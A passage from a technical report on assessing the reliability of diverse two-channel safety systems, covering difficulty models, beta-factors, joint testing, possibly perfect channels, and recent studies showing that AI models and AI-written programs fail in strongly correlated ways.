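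Their formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues show that a similar formula holds for two specific programs if we replace the difficulty with a function for each program that is 1 where the program fails and 0 elsewhere. Suppose each of two programs always fails on its own fixed tenth of the hard demands. The joint pfd is zero if the two tenths do not overlap and 10⁻³ if they coincide.

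Hardware can behave in the same way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which can provide enough cooling. If one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

### Different methods, different hard demands

Developers can try to make different demands hard for the two channels, for example by requiring different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each development method its own difficulty function. If a program developed by method A fails on demand x with probability θ_A(x), and one developed by method B with probability θ_B(x), then

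P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)θ_B(X)] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)),

where p_A and p_B are the average pfds of the two methods. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the joint pfd is then smaller than the product.

To see this, suppose instead that a different 1% of demands is hard for each channel. Each pfd is still 10⁻³, but the two channels never fail together. The covariance is −10⁻⁶, which exactly cancels the product of the two pfds. A small overlap removes this advantage. If 1% of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B, the joint pfd is 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁶, the same as for independent channels. With an overlap of 10%, it is 10⁻⁵.

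Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider the second case rather contrived, and they currently see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. They also warn against relying on channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Measuring different quantities protects against the physical failure of a sensor, but it does not ensure that the designers' mistakes will be unrelated.

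Using different methods can be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. If two programs from method A make as good a pair, on average, as two from method B, a mixed pair is at least as good as either of those pairs. But if B produces much less reliable programs, the mixed pair may be worse than two programs from A. Diversity can have other disadvantages too. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, but the aircraft's safety certification did not depend on it.

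### What the assessor can still bound

Without any assumption about dependence, the joint pfd is at most the smaller of the two pfds, because the channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails. For two channels with pfds of 10⁻³, the system pfd is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 10⁻³, so the second channel does not improve the claim. Real programs can reach this bound exactly, as versions 8 and 20 did in the 1986 experiment.

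A tighter bound needs some knowledge of how difficulty varies. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A p_B + √(Var(θ_A) × Var(θ_B)).

If both variances are 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, as in the first example, this gives 10⁻⁴. In practice, the variances are hard to find because estimating the difficulty of a demand requires many independently developed programs. If the assessor knows only that both pfds equal p, each variance could be as large as p(1 − p), which happens when each demand causes either all programs or none to fail. The bound is then p² + p(1 − p) = p, which is no better than the bound from the separate pfds.

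Sometimes the assessor knows how difficulty varies for one channel. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a reactor protection system with software in only one of its two channels. Engineers could divide the demands into fewer than 20 types and estimate the hardware channel's pfd for each, but they had only an overall pfd for the software. The conservative calculation assigns as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of demand on which the hardware is weakest, then to the next weakest, until it has accounted for the software's entire pfd.

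Suppose the hardware channel fails with probability 0.01 on a type that makes up 1% of demands and with probability 10⁻⁴ on the rest, so its overall pfd is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the software's pfd is 10⁻³, then in the worst case all its failures fall in the first type, and it fails on a tenth of those demands. The joint pfd is then at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. This is twenty times lower than the bound from the separate pfds, but fifty times higher than their product. Bishop and colleagues warn that the calculation assumes independent failures within each type of demand, and is too optimistic if difficulty also varies within a type. If the hardware is equally reliable on every demand, the channels fail independently, however the software's failures are distributed.

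Littlewood and Rushby show that one channel's failure probability can also be multiplied by the probability that the other channel contains any fault. The product is a conservative bound on the probability that both channels fail.

### The beta-factor

Engineers often allow for dependence with a single number, the beta-factor β. This is the probability that, when one channel fails, the other also fails from a common cause. If both channels have the same pfd p, the joint pfd is roughly βp. With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, this gives 10⁻⁴, as in the example with shared hard demands.

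There is little evidence for particular values. Littlewood cites a 1981 study of hardware by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. With values in that range, two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³ give a system pfd between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴. Bourne and colleagues also considered a system that works only if at least two of its three components work, and that must have a failure probability below 10⁻³. Each component could have a failure probability as high as 1.8 × 10⁻² if the components failed independently, but it must be below 5 × 10⁻³ when realistic common-cause failures are included.

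Littlewood also doubts that β stays the same as the channels improve. Suppose that each channel has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³, half of it from the shared hard demands and half from its own faults, which cause failures scattered over all demands. The joint pfd is about 10⁻⁴, so β is about 0.05. If testing then removes the scattered faults, each channel's pfd falls to 10⁻³, but the joint pfd hardly changes and β doubles to 0.1. An engineer who kept the old β would claim a joint pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true figure.

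There is some evidence that testing has this effect. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may most easily catch the faults found in only one program. In their reply to critics, they cited Shimeall and Leveson's later study of eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. However, Littlewood saw little hard evidence on the question and noted that the techniques that make channels more reliable might be just as good at removing common faults.

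### Testing the pair

The assessor could avoid the question of dependence by testing the two channels together as a black box, recording only whether the whole system fails. The zero-failure rule then applies to the system's own pfd, so a claim of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free demands, a thousand times as many as a claim of 10⁻³ for each channel. The shorter test of 3,000 demands provides little evidence about joint failures. In the first example, where the joint pfd is a hundred times the product, the chance of seeing no joint failure in that test is 74%.

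The testers can also record each channel's failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, calculated how much this helps. In one of their examples, the assessor already knows that the channels' pfds are 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, and considers every joint pfd between 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ equally plausible. The system then handles 10,000 demands without a joint failure. Without records of each channel's failures, the assessor can be 95% sure that the joint pfd is below 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. If the testers recorded ten failures of one channel and five of the other, the 95% bound falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

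If neither channel failed, the figure is 4.85 × 10⁻⁴, slightly worse than before the test. The assessor knows how often each channel fails, and channels that fail together leave more demands free of any failure, so a perfect record is weak evidence that their failures coincide. The gain also depends on the prior. With a Dirichlet prior, which statisticians often choose for this kind of problem because it makes the calculation easy, the record of channel failures does not affect the result. Even the most favourable log in the example improves the bound by a factor of only 1.6, and leaves it 360 times higher than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that multiplication would give.

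## Do AI models, and programs written by AI, fail independently?

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. They have made it easy to produce many versions of a program and test whether the versions fail independently. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested for independent failure in programs written by AI and in answers that AI models give directly, and found strong dependence between failures in both.

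### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the interceptor specification from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment to five coding agents. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 models and three programming languages. Following the 1986 procedure, the researchers ran the 48 versions that passed the acceptance test on a million random cases and checked their outputs against a new reference program.

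Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 cases. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 115 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 429 cases, which is 29 standard deviations above the expected number.

The agents' programs were no more independent than the students' programs in 1986, even though the observed number of coincidences is only 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. The ratio is lower because the worst version fails so often that it accounts for most of the 115 expected coincidences. Without that version, we would expect only about 30, and at least 419 of the observed coincidences would remain.

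The published counts of failing pairs and triples imply that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 cases. In a one-out-of-two system, a randomly chosen pair of versions would therefore fail together on an average of 57 cases in a million, whereas multiplying their separate failure probabilities would give about 0.1 in a million. All of these joint failures come from 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs, and the other 974 pairs never fail together.

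### What voting achieved, and what a clean test bounds

Ron and colleagues also combined the versions into every possible three-version voting system. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 of the 17,296 triples had no failures at all. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. Without the worst version, the mean falls only from 173 to 123. Of the 11,844 clean triples, 10,296 contain at least two versions that never failed on their own, so the third could not have made the triple fail.

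By the zero-failure rule, a million cases without a failure give 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, provided the triple was chosen before the test. An engineer who tests thousands of triples and then picks one that never failed may have picked a lucky one. The bound also applies only to the profile tested, which was uniform over the possible inputs and not taken from real use. It depends on the reference program too, since a mistake that the reference shares with the versions would not show up as a failure. A million cases without a failure do not support a claim of 10⁻⁷, however many versions vote. The 27 single programs that never failed have the same bound as the triples that never failed.

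### How much of the possible gain voting realises

One specification is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

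Nogueira and colleagues measure redundancy effectiveness, the actual gain in reliability from voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. They sum each gain over many groups of programs before dividing. A program or voting system counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose that three programs each fail one test out of 30. None is reliable alone, so their average reliability is 0. If the failures fall on tests at random, there is a chance of about 0.9 that no two programs fail the same test, in which case the majority is always right. The expected gain under independence is therefore about 0.9. If all three programs actually fail the same test, voting gains nothing and the effectiveness is 0.

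Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five, whereas independent failures would have given about 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five. The best pairing of models reached 0.59 for groups of three and 0.69 for groups of five. The most reliable pairing had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of its stronger model alone.

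The independence baseline treats all tests as equally hard for a given program, so the measure counts varying difficulty as dependence. This is the right choice for an assessor because, as the difficulty models show, coincident failures harm a system whether they come from a shared mistake or from a demand that is hard for every program.

### Shared errors in the models' own answers

A component may also be an AI model, such as one that classifies images or judges whether an action is safe. Dependence between such models is hard to measure because raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. At 60% accuracy, they would match on only 52%, so the more accurate pair looks more dependent even though neither pair is. Counting joint errors has the opposite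 effect, making accurate models look less dependent because they make fewer errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. A system that relies on two models disagreeing to reveal an error would miss these shared errors. But the measure does not include how often both models are wrong, so an assessor cannot use it alone to calculate a joint failure probability.

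Another approach is to subtract the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. If two 90%-accurate models match on 91% of questions, their agreement is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and 100%, so they score 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

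To get from such scores to a bound, an assessor has to put accuracy back in. For two models with error probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets, reading each model's verdict from its text output and, with a simple classifier called a probe, from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

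Gorbett and colleagues conclude that correlation is the weaker of the two terms, and that choosing a checker by its family helps little. This is true at the error rates they measured, where the product p₁p₂ is several per cent, but it does not carry over to safety systems. If both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶ and a correlation of 0.26 adds 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, so nearly all of the joint pfd comes from the correlation. When the pfds are equal and small, ρ is nearly equal to the beta-factor.

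They also studied how much can be learned about shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error, and counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the joint error rate. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, they can't be distinguished from two models that are right. An assessor can therefore use unlabelled data to show that dependence exists, but not that it is small.

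### Larger groups of models

For three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models are wrong together, even if every correlation is known exactly. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair has zero correlation. If the three are fully independent, all of them are wrong on one question in eight. If instead the number of wrong models is always odd, with each such pattern equally likely, all three are wrong on one question in four. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

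Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counts the questions that every model gets wrong. The paper proves the general result that a scheme can't be right on these questions if it outputs one of the models' answers, whether it votes or sends each question to the most suitable model. Its accuracy is therefore at most one minus the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong.

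Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong (5.2%). The best model got 16.4% wrong, and the other 66 models also failed on almost a third of those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3% of problems. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested were wrong on 5 of 63 (7.9%).

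Because these counts are small, an assessor who wants a conservative figure should use the upper end of the 95% intervals, which is 8.1% for mathematics and 17.6% for programming. Chen uses the lower end, which is cautious for someone deciding whether a combination of models could be worth paying for. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the measured rate, because it would look like a failure of every model.

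Similar figures come from panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

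k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which for nine judges gives 2.2. With this correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 1/0.39, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous it was still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the disputed items may have no clearly correct answer, but the models' errors remained strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

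### Where the overlap comes from

Ambiguity in the specification is one cause. In the interceptor task, the rule about angles can be computed in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ once the program compares numbers with a tolerance. Some versions used a different method from the reference program and failed in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues trace most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the largest group of failures shows that the requirement was clear enough and the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

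Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Low overlap between failures in a test can therefore make programs seem more diverse than they are.

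How hard a question is for people seems to explain little of why models fail together. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. But questions that are easy for people can still be hard for models, so neither result rules out that models fail together on questions that only they find hard.

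Shared training data is a plausible cause, but none of these studies varied the data while holding the rest constant. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy and other known features, which is small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public source links the two. An assessor therefore cannot establish diversity from the suppliers' names.

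Evidence conflicts on whether better models will fail more independently. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. But Nogueira et al. found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because stronger models avoided the simple errors that weak models share. The first two studies measured which wrong options models chose, while the third measured whether programs failed tests. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how the next generation of models will behave.

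### What reduces it

Mixing models is the most effective measure tested so far. In the contest problems, mixing models raised effectiveness for groups of three from 0.27 to 0.44, compared with 0.37 to 0.44 for mixing programming languages and 0.41 to 0.44 for mixing prompts. In the interceptor experiment, changing the agent or the language often did not change which cases a faulty version failed on. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

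Changes to the prompt did not help Kohli's judges either, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.9 effective votes, fewer than before, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Whether models all fail on the same question can depend more on the form of the task than on the choice of models. When Chen posed 130 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. With the options removed, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. A model that cannot work out the answer can still pick the correct option by chance. With dozens of models, at least one usually does, but such guesses would give little assurance in a protection system.

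Separating the builder of a program from its tester also helps. An agent that misreads a specification can repeat the mistake in its tests, so that the faulty program passes. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small software services and compared the builder's own tests with those of a separate AI verifier. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation or code detected more of the faults. Using a model from another provider brought no further improvement. Apart from the planted faults, the builder's programs were correct, so the gain came from testing behaviour that the builder had overlooked. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a builder and a separate verifier would misread a specification in the same way.

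### Perception networks

Two perception systems in an automated car can also fail together, by missing the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) develops measures for this and tests them in a driving simulator, combining different detection networks and different cameras. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one network gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If a scene contains a person whom both networks detect, a bicycle that one detects and a dog that neither detects, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The combined system's reliability must lie between these two values, whatever voting rule the car uses.

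One minus the coverage is the joint error rate, which an assessor can compare directly with the product of the networks' separate error rates. The comparison requires images with every object labelled, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a real road. It must also include the conditions in which all the networks perform poorly.

Different types of sensor can still fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that algorithms sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background, which makes radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) more likely to miss the same object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that delay or freeze sensor data before the car combines it. It considers it reasonable to assume independence in some isolated conditions, such as when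 sunlight blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. An assessor could use that assumption for the sunlight hazard, but not for the perception system as a whole.

### Values an assessor could defend

The table shows the joint pfd implied by the measured dependence for two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³. The measure of dependence for the interceptor programs is the average share of one version's failures that also occur in a second version, and for the other studies it is the correlation between errors.

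| Evidence | Dependence | Joint pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Ron and colleagues, all 48 versions | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ron and colleagues, without the worst version | 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 to 0.35 | 2.6 to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chen, mathematics | 0.53 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No assumption about dependence | 1 | 10⁻³ |

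The measured values are similar to the range of 0.07 to 0.4 that Bourne and colleagues gave for hardware in 1981. On this evidence, adding a second AI channel would typically reduce the pfd by a factor of between two and seven, compared with a factor of a thousand if the channels failed independently.

Even these values are averages, so an assessor should not treat them as bounds. Apart from the interceptor programs, they come from models that were wrong on a substantial share of the questions. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same at a pfd of 10⁻³, and it may well rise. Removing the worst program from the interceptor experiment doubled the dependence, because the other programs did not share most of its failures. This is consistent with Littlewood's argument about the beta-factor. The average is also a poor guide to a particular pair, because some pairs fail identically and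 others never fail together.

Without test results for the actual pair, the only conservative beta-factor is therefore 1, which gives the second channel no credit. A value of 0.3 to 0.5 is a reasonable working estimate for two different AI models during design, but a safety case would have to present it as a judgement. To claim a lower value, the assessor needs to test the two channels together on labelled demands from the real profile.

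## What is gained if one channel may be free of faults?

An assessor who does not know how often two channels fail together can give the second one no credit, unless there is some other reason to trust it. The hard-wired channel at Sizewell B may offer such a reason. It is so simple that, according to Littlewood and Rushby, its designers might have been able to argue that it contains no design faults. Nobody thought it plausible to claim this for the software channel, which has 100,000 lines of code. Besides tripping the reactor, that channel tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts so that it is available as much of the time as possible.

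A channel is called possibly perfect if it may be free of design faults. A perfect channel, in this sense, never has a failure caused by its design, however long it operates. A broken component could still stop it, and the assessor has to allow for that separately. The probability of imperfection is the chance that the channel contains a design fault that could make it fail. A regulator is unlikely to accept that this chance is zero, but might accept that it is small.

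A program is perfect if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, whereas a correct program meets its written requirements in every detail. A channel that displays the wrong date can still be perfect, and a channel can be correct but imperfect if one of its requirements is dangerous.

### Why these two numbers can be multiplied

Let p be the pfd of the complex channel, A, and let q be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Suppose for now that the assessor knows both numbers. On a random demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The system cannot fail if A works, and it cannot fail if B is perfect. That leaves one combination, so

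P(system fails) = P(A fails and B is imperfect) × P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect).

Nobody knows the last factor. It is the chance that a faulty B fails on a demand that has already defeated A, and it could be high if both channels find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Rushby give it the least favourable value, 1, which means that a faulty B fails every time A does. This leaves

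P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

The final step requires "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" to be independent events. They are, given p and q, because B's development determined whether it contains a fault before the demand occurred. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate this with two urns. One holds all the demands that might occur, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other holds all the programs that B's development process might have produced, with black balls for the imperfect ones. A demand is a draw from the first urn and B's development was a draw from the second, so the colour of one ball gives no information about the colour of the other.

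The argument does not work if "B is imperfect" is replaced by "B fails", because both channels face the same demand. If A has failed, the demand is probably hard, which makes B more likely to fail too, so the assessor would need the covariance from the difficulty models. Whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a hard demand does not make B more likely to be imperfect. Hard demands can still make a faulty B fail together with A, but the factor of 1 already covers the worst case, in which a faulty B fails whenever A does.

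In the earlier example, all of A's failures fell on a hard 1% of demands, and two ordinary channels with pfds of 10⁻³ had a joint pfd of 10⁻⁴. Suppose instead that B has a probability of 10⁻³ of being faulty, and that a faulty B fails on every hard demand. The probability of system failure is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶.

This 10⁻⁶ is an average over the channels that the developers might have built. The B they did build is either perfect, in which case the system never fails, or imperfect, in which case the system may be no better than A alone. The chance that the system ever fails is therefore at most q, however many demands it meets. If B is only known to have a small pfd, the bound on the chance of failure grows with the number of demands. Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2015 that 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and the same confidence for 10,000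 demands requires about 10⁻⁶, whereas 99% confidence in perfection is enough for any number of demands.

The product bound also improves on a common informal argument. Zhao and colleagues report seeing a safety argument that multiplied the pfds of two channels and defended the result on the grounds that both figures were well above the true ones. Nobody can tell whether such margins outweigh the dependence between the channels' failures. For example, if the true pfds are 10⁻⁴, the engineers claim 10⁻³ for each, and B fails on 30% of the demands on which A fails, then the true joint pfd is 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the claimed 10⁻⁶. With the product bound, p × q is certainly a safe bound if p and q are both certainly too high.

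### Doubt about the two numbers

In practice the assessor knows neither p nor q. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then at most the expected value of p × q. That expected value equals the product of the two separate expected values only if the assessor's doubts about p and q are unrelated.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the project team understood the reactor well. If it did, p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻³; if not, p is 10⁻² and q is 0.1. The expected values are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for p and 1.1 × 10⁻² for q, and their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the expected value of p × q is about 10⁻⁴, roughly eight times higher, because p and q are both high in the same case.

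Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both channels should link the doubts in this way, such as a shared sensor or a safety requirement that everybody misunderstood. They collect all such doubts in one number, C, the probability that a common cause of this kind exists. If it does, they assume that A fails on every demand and that B is imperfect, so the system always fails. If it does not, they treat the doubts about the channels as independent. This gives

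P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q are now the expected values if there is no common cause. In a 2009 report, Littlewood and Rushby suggested 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for both p and q:

10⁻⁵ + 0.99999 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

C accounts for 91% of this. As the table shows, the evidence about the channels matters little once p × q is smaller than C.

| C | p | q | Bound on the system pfd |
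|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 1 (no credit for B) | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Most of the benefit comes from reducing q from 1 to 10⁻². Littlewood and Rushby used this more cautious value in the 2011 journal version because nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. Making the claim about B ten times weaker increases the bound by less than a factor of two.

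Littlewood and Rushby also argue that frequent failures of A on one type of demand are no reason to think B less likely to be perfect, because a machine-checked proof covers hard cases as reliably as easy ones. The 2017 paper, which Littlewood co-wrote, argues instead that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is harder than the assessor had thought, and so lower the assessor's confidence in B. This seems right, since developers are more likely to make mistakes on a hard problem, including mistakes in the specification on which a proof relies. C must also cover this link between the doubts about A and B, which is a reason not to make C very small.

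### Claim limits

Littlewood and Rushby think C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ if it covered only genuine common causes. The two channels share little equipment, and the requirements they share are the critical safety requirements, which the whole safety case examines. They chose 10⁻⁵ because C must also account for the links between the assessor's doubts.

The figure comes from British claim limits. British assessors commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and the guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Such a limit reflects the judgement that some doubt about requirements and shared equipment always remains. In the formula, it also stops engineers from arguing for a value of C so low that it no longer covers the links between doubts, which would make it wrong to multiply p by q.

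The whole Sizewell B protection system was supposed to reach 10⁻⁷. A C of 10⁻⁵ is a hundred times higher, so no amount of evidence about the two channels could support the requirement with this method. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that claims of 10⁻⁷ may deserve scepticism, or that the method may be too crude for such systems because it puts real common causes and linked doubts into the same number.

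Even 10⁻⁵ is hard to defend if we take C literally, since it requires 99.999% confidence that the channels have no common fault. The figure is easier to defend as the product of two probabilities. If there is a 1% chance of a common fault, and such a fault would make the system fail on at most one demand in a thousand, the possibility of a common fault adds at most 10⁻⁵ to the system pfd. Tests of A can support the one-in-a-thousand figure, because the system cannot fail more often than A does. But this only works if the testers would recognise the failures. If everybody has misunderstood a requirement, the testers probably expect the wrong answer too.

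### What a proof can contribute

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, normally checked by a computer, to show that a design or program meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input, so it can support a claim of perfection in a way that a finite number of tests cannot. Formal verification applies to software as well as hard-wired circuits, and Littlewood and Rushby expected that even the simple channels of future reactors would use software.

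To reach a probability of imperfection, Littlewood and Rushby consider how a channel could still be faulty after engineers verify it, and divide a budget of 10⁻³ among the possibilities. The safety requirement itself may be wrong, which they count under C. The specification may contradict itself, in which case anything can be proved from it. Engineers can rule out contradiction by using a form of specification that is always consistent, or by showing that something satisfies all the specification's axioms, so it needs no share of the budget.

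The main danger is usually a consistent specification that does not express what the engineers meant. Researchers who ran automated checks on a number of specifications in the Z notation, some from industry, found flaws in most of them. Littlewood and Rushby recommend challenging a specification before relying on it, by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should be false have counterexamples.

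The analysis may also have gaps. Engineers may have verified an algorithm but made a mistake when coding it, or the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds. If a project uses several tools, they may interpret the same specification differently. Thorough testing on the real equipment, with test cases generated from the specification, can reveal such gaps. If both channels run on the same type of computer, doubts about that computer belong in C.

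Finally, the proof tool may be unsound, meaning that it can accept a false theorem. Some tools, such as HOL Light, reduce every proof to a few basic rules, so that only a small core has to be right. HOL Light's core has about 400 lines, and a strengthened version of the tool has proved it sound. Littlewood and Rushby allow 10⁻⁴ for unsound tools, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong specifications and gaps together. Adding the shares is safe even if the mistakes are related, because the chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

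The shares are expert judgements, not backed by statistics. Littlewood and Rushby consider a figure "on the order of" 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ plausible for wrong specifications, and a similar one for gaps. If each were 10⁻³, these two items alone would add up to twice the budget. The journal version's 10⁻² is easier to defend and, as the table shows, little is lost by using it. Whatever the figure, the claim of perfection is lost if B fails once in its final tests or the final analysis finds one fault. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.

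### What a failure-free record can contribute

Tests of B provide only weak evidence that it is perfect. In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, 10,000 failure-free demands raised the lowest possible probability of perfection only from 90% to 94.7%, and a longer test would not raise it further. The tests rule out large pfds, but in the worst case 5% of the prior probability is on pfds so close to zero that no test could distinguish them from perfection.

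To get the probability of imperfection below 10⁻³, the assessor has to exclude some priors. If the regulator accepts the earlier restriction to single-peaked Beta curves, 100,000 failure-free demands reduce this probability to about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

The record of similar systems is another source of evidence. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) studied how much an assessor can learn from earlier products of the same development process. In their simplest model, an unknown share of the process's products are perfect, and every imperfect product has a pfd of 10⁻³. The assessor begins with a 5% doubt that this share is at least 90%, and a 10% doubt that it is at least 99%.

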